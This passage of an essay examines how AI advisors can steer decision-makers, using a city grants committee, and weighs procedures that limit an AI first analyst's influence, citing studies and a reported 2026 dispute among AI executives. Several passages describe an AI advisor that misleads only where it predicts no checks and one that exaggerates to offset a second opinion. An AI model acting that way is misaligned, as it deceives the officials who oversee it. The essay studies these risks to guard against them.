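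People who worry about AI advisors answer that a human advisor reaches only a few decision-makers, who still do most of the important thinking themselves. For instance, these decision-makers consider who gains from the advice and talk to people who disagree with it. An AI system can advise thousands of offices at once and also summarize the documents that officials would use to check its advice.

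A dishonest AI advisor is easier to catch when it is used in many places. If ten cities used the same system, each did ten checks and all shared the results, the chance of investigating at least one misleading recommendation would rise from 19 to 87 percent. The cities would still have to recognize that the recommendation was more than an honest mistake. The system might also mislead people only where it predicted no checks.

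The two sides are closer than they first appear, since both worry about leaders who defer to AI on everything because it is so capable. The record of human advisors is reassuring about a committee that still reads some of the files and hears from people outside the system, but much less so about one that uses the same model to write and review the analysis. The argument also assumes an AI system that pursues hidden goals consistently for years, since a model with only an accidental slant wouldn't time its influence so carefully.

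### Losing influence without any scheming

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose control without any AI system seeking it. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation to function. If AI takes over most of the work, that reason weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, for example, has less need to keep its citizens satisfied.

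Competition then makes the process hard to stop, because organizations that keep people involved may lose out to those that don't. Citizens could try to use the state to protect their economic power, but companies that profit from replacing people would have growing wealth to spend on influencing the state and public opinion.

In the city committee, the process might begin when two clerks who used to read the applications retire and the city doesn't replace them. Members have no time to read the files, so they get used to accepting the shortlist. Applicants learn to write for the AI system and stop calling members to explain their projects. Ten years later the committee still has formal authority and votes on every grant, but it has lost most of its real authority because nobody there knows how to assess an application. The tests for manipulation and overreach wouldn't have caught this, because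 every step was open and the committee agreed to it.

The early steps are easy to believe, since they need only ordinary pressure to save time and money. Kulveit and colleagues also conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe, which is far more speculative. Institutions sometimes rebuild expertise, as Congress did when it created CBO to end its dependence on the White House's figures. Kulveit and colleagues would expect recovery to be harder if people were losing influence in the economy, culture and politics at the same time, because each loss makes the others harder to reverse.

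### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should deliberately hand decisions to AI. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. On this view, refusing to let AI decide becomes irrational or even unethical once it can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

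Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

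Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called it "a terrible idea" to let AI govern, but distinguished this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said such automation could save many lives, but that some uses might have to slow down or stop, including AI that builds its own successors with too little supervision. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he didn't address his previous remarks. Axios stood by its report (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

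Rival executives had already publicly supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, endorsing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

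Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry silently expects AI to take over the running of institutions. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026), he said people share this expectation because they consider it inevitable, not because they agree it is good, and he urged his audience to reject it. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a written version of the lecture, Ball stresses that these are his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

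Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed about the slogans. Castro suggests the executives may be less divided in practice than their rhetoric implies, which seems right, since Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they oppose letting AI run society. All three also had commercial reasons to sound reassuring, because their companies sell increasingly autonomous products and Anthropic had gone public the week before.

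None of these statements settles who should write a first analysis. Cutting forty applications to ten looks like a task under Amodei's distinction, but it also determines what the committee can choose. The comparison with self-driving cars doesn't help much either, because no one can mark a committee's grants right or wrong the way they can count crashes.

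## Procedures that limit the first analyst's influence, and their costs

A committee can decide when its members see an AI analysis, how many analyses they get and what each one must contain, even though it can't settle how much authority society should give AI. Most of these procedures take time, and some make decisions worse when the AI's analysis is good.

### Two separate judgments

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI system each decide a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

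*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten sets of yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. The data covered 1,229 people and nearly 42,000 decisions. The tree was more accurate on all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, and needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the difference comes from those. The table shows how often each procedure gave the right answer in those cases.

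| | AI right, person wrong | AI wrong, person right |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the AI's advice and can switch | 34% | 80% |
| A second person decides without seeing it | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly stuck to their own answers. That protected them when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in 77 percent of cases, so they lost more than they gained.

By these figures, the AI's answer prevails in about 29 percent of disagreements under ordinary advice and about 64 percent under the tree. The tree stops the AI from influencing how people think, but it gives the AI something close to a vote. A committee that wants AI to decide less may not like this, even if the committee's decisions improve.

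The tree also depends on an AI that is usually right. It was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those gaps held elsewhere, the tree would do worse than advice whenever the AI was right less than about 53 percent of the time. The tree also depends on a competent second person. Berger and colleagues compared it with AI advice that included explanations, and the tree did worse in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task at which people did hardly better than chance.

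Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had given in other studies, so no one in this research used the tree itself. If people did use it, the second person would know that someone had disagreed with the AI, which might change how they judged the case.

The tree can also replace a panel of people. If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then:

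accuracy of the tree = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The three terms cover the ways the tree can reach a right answer: the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, or only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With *h* at 0.7 and *a* at 0.8, the tree is right 83 percent of the time and uses an average of 1.38 human judgments per case. A majority vote of three people is right 78 percent of the time and uses an average of 2.42 judgments, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

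In practice, people and AI systems often make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the tree on six datasets. The tree beat the three-person vote on all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, with 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on every dataset.

The city committee could use the tree to decide which applications to shortlist. But it couldn't check the tree's accuracy, because nobody knows which grants are the right ones to make. A project that both the first reader and the AI reject would also be dropped without discussion, however good it is.

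### Thinking before reading

Members can also write down their own views before they read the AI's analysis, but experiments have given mixed results on whether this improves final decisions. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested whether thinking first helps when people are short of time. The 393 participants received conflicting documents about a contaminated town and were asked to write an essay justifying a decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and access to a chatbot at different times. The scores mainly reflect how many valid arguments the essays contained.

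| Chatbot available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| In the first third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| In the last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did worst when they had 10 minutes, but the order reversed when they had 30. No two of the 30-minute groups differed by a statistically significant amount, but the overall finding that the effect of timing depended on the time available was very unlikely to be due to chance. With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, with about as many arguments. So a committee that asks members to think first should give them enough time. If they get the papers only an hour before the meeting, the rule could do more harm than good.

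Seeing the evidence before an AI's answer may not make people better judges in the long run. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 American adults practised checking health claims, with some seeing the AI's answer first and others the evidence first. About eight days later, most of them judged new claims without the AI's answer. The evidence-first group showed no advantage and may have done slightly worse. But the AI was always right during practice, so the experiment couldn't show whether seeing the evidence first protects people from its mistakes.

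Another method is to consider the opposite. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that people judged evidence about the death penalty more evenly when they asked themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite result. Telling people to be fair didn't help. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or a low price. That price had less influence on experts who first gave reasons why it might be wrong.

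The evidence for AI-written text is weaker. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan, a second said what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the "what if" questions. But neither group clearly differed from people who did no exercise, and participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

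In one of the paper's statistical models, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy. That model also reverses which tasks people found hard, so it may contain a coding mistake, which makes the result hard to rely on.

Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that people rely less on bad advice when they consider why it might be wrong. The experiment instead made people decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask to see it. These methods reduced overreliance, but people tended to dislike the most effective ones, so a committee might drop a useful procedure because its members find it annoying.

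### Advice from several AI systems

A second AI analysis might reveal what the first one missed. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people in Japan to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisors, each of which was right 70 percent of the time, and could change their answers.

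In two of the three tasks, people made better decisions with three advisors than with one. For example, when people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent. Decisions were no better with five advisors than with three.

People found a unanimous panel hard to resist. The table shows how often people with three advisors kept a correct answer when most of the panel was wrong.

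| Task | All three advisors wrong | Two of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Whether someone wanted a second date | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting advisor made people much more likely to trust their own judgment when it was correct. But when a panel of five split three to two, the advice didn't improve accuracy, and some people said disagreement confused them. A committee that uses several AI systems should therefore see their disagreements as well as the majority view, but probably not from five systems at once.

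The advisors in this experiment were simple decision-making programs, with explanations written by one language model. The researchers chose programs that were equally accurate and often disagreed. Commercial chatbots may disagree less often.

### A personal AI as second advisor

A committee member might privately ask a personal AI assistant about the official analysis. Liu and Sinchaisri modeled how the first advisor would respond. In their model, the member averages their own view with the advice, giving more weight to sources they trust more. The first advisor knows these weights and can predict what the personal AI will say.

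Suppose a member thinks the youth centre needs $40,000, and the first advisor wants the member to settle on $60,000. The member weights the first advisor's figure and their own equally. If the member also consults the personal AI, whose figure is $40,000, they give that figure as much weight as the other two combined. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

| Chance that the member consults the personal AI | First advisor's best recommendation | Result without the personal AI | Result with it |
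|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 60 | – |
| 50% | 88 | 64 | 52 |
| 100% | 120 | – | 60 |

If the member always consults the personal AI, the first advisor can predict the second opinion, exaggerate more to offset it, and still get its way. The first advisor loses control when it doesn't know whether the member will ask for a second opinion, or what that opinion will be.

This assumes that the member never becomes suspicious, but someone who expected a figure near $40,000 would probably question a recommendation of $120,000. Offsetting the personal AI can also help if $60,000 really is the right amount. In the city manager game, players had an average error of 24.9 when the official advice was designed to cancel the personal AI's error, compared with 30.3 when it was unadjusted, though that difference could be chance.

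The game also suggests that small inconveniences discourage people from getting a second opinion. To see the personal AI's forecast, players had to type a code within a few seconds. They obtained the forecast in 51 percent of rounds with a four-character code, but only 25 percent with a ten-character code. Some tried and failed, and all players saw the longer codes later, when they may have been tired. Still, 20 of the 69 players did not obtain the forecast in any of the ten rounds that required a code.

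### Whether several models give independent views

If *n* models make equally large errors, and the correlation between any two models' errors is *r*, then:

typical error of the average = one model's typical error × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*)

If three models make independent errors, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by 42 percent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. With that correlation, averaging reduces the typical error by only 8 percent.

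Spiro probably goes too far in concluding that the three models are in effect a single source with some noise. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even excellent independent forecasters would have correlated errors. The models are also old now.

Exam questions are a cleaner test because a model that doesn't know the answer can choose among several wrong ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A reader who saw every model's answer would almost always see the right one, but would still have to recognize it.

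Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they were more accurate models. Models from the same family were especially similar, so asking two versions of one company's chatbot may add very little. A committee might get more from a second system by giving it a different job, such as making the best case for the excluded projects.

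### Cheap rival analyses

AI gives the first analyst much of this influence, but it can also make that influence easier to challenge by making alternatives easier to write. By the simple bound given earlier, a draft's power is limited by the effort needed to redraft it. If a second AI system can produce a new shortlist in minutes, members have less reason to accept a bad one.

Someone still has to read the alternative and decide which version is better. If an application takes half an hour to read properly, a member who rebuilds the shortlist by hand needs 20 hours to read all forty. A second AI system might produce a rival shortlist of ten that shares six projects with the first. Eight projects then appear on only one of the lists, and reading those takes four hours. That is 80 percent less reading, but four hours is enough to put most members off.

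Each additional rival list gives the committee more to read. Anyone can produce these lists easily, so applicants and lobbyists can also send the committee polished analyses of their own. Members could ask an AI system to compare them all, but its output would then determine which differences counted as important. CBO was an effective rival to the White House partly because Congress had its own staff to produce and explain the figures, whereas a chatbot provides the figures without that staff.

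### Rules for the document and the meeting

AlgorithmWatch has proposed three tentative principles for officials who use chatbots:

- Treat anything an AI writes as a first draft, full of choices that someone else made.
- Show how you challenged or accepted those choices.
- Record and discuss experiences with AI across the organization.

AlgorithmWatch hasn't tested these principles, and it questions whether keeping records changes behavior or just creates paperwork. It also notes that an official can satisfy a "human in the loop" rule by skimming a document and approving it. More specific rules would help, though the evidence for them is uneven.

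The analysis could **list the rejected options**, giving each of the thirty excluded projects one line with the reason for leaving it out. Members could then ask about a project they would otherwise never have heard of. The support for this rule is theoretical and comes from Banchio and colleagues' model of hidden options. A member could also read a few of the rejected applications at random to judge their worth independently. If two of the thirty were good enough to fund, reading five would give a 31 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

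**Publishing the system's assumptions and prompts** lets a member see, for example, that it counted costs over only three years, and ask about later ones. AlgorithmWatch also supports trying several prompts for the same task, which would show whether the ranking depends on the wording. In an experiment on a related kind of disclosure, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI writing assistant after seeing a description of its values. But people who use less of an assistant's text can still be influenced by it. In the autocomplete experiments, opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions, and warnings about bias didn't help.

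The analysis could **show the ranking under other weights** by giving a threshold for each project, like the 44 percent weight on fairness at which the youth centre overtook the cycle path. Members could then spend their time on the projects whose rank depends on the weights. The calculation is easy, but it may not change how members vote.

**Keeping the right to amend** has the most theory behind it, along with the evidence from Oregon and laboratory committees, but all of that concerns human agenda setters. When an AI writes the shortlist, members must also be able to add projects it excluded. Otherwise, they can change the size of a grant but not which projects are eligible for one.

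One procedure is to separate facts from recommendations. For example, a member could read about the youth centre's costs and attendance before seeing whether the system recommends funding it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested part of this idea by showing some people only an AI's prediction and others a prediction with a persuasive or narrative explanation. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, mainly when it was wrong, and didn't improve their accuracy. This is a reason to keep persuasive language out of recommendations. But the experiment didn't test showing people facts without a recommendation, and the choice of facts can also be slanted.

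### What the procedures would cost the city committee

The following estimates are illustrative, not published results. They assume five members and half an hour to read an application properly. The estimate for the tree also assumes that the members and the AI each keep a quarter of the applications and that their choices are unrelated, so they disagree about 15 of the 40.

| Procedure | Extra work | Total hours |
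|---|---|---|
| Confirmation tree | One member reads each application, and another rereads the 15 disputed ones | 27.5 |
| Thinking first | Each member spends an hour on the project abstracts and notes their favorites | 5 |
| Considering the opposite | Each member spends two minutes on the case against each of the ten shortlisted projects | 1.7 |
| Rival AI shortlist | Staff spend 15 minutes producing it, and one member reads the eight disputed applications | 4.3 |
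| List of rejected projects | Staff check it for half an hour, and each member reads it for ten minutes | 1.3 |
| Assumptions and prompts | Staff write them up in half an hour, and each member reads them for five minutes | 0.9 |
| Rankings under other weights | Staff prepare them in half an hour, and each member reads them for five minutes | 0.9 |
| Facts separate from recommendations | Staff spend an hour reorganizing the document | 1 |
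| Right to amend | All five members debate an amendment for 15 minutes | 1.3 per amendment |

By comparison, the members would need a total of 100 hours to read every application, and less than one hour to read only the two-page summary. The rules for the document take little enough work to try without much evidence. The tree takes far more work and has the best evidence for accuracy, but that evidence comes from questions with right answers.

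The tree has another benefit that the accuracy figures don't measure. At least one member would have read each application in full, so someone at the meeting could point out that the summary had omitted the youth centre's expensive lease.
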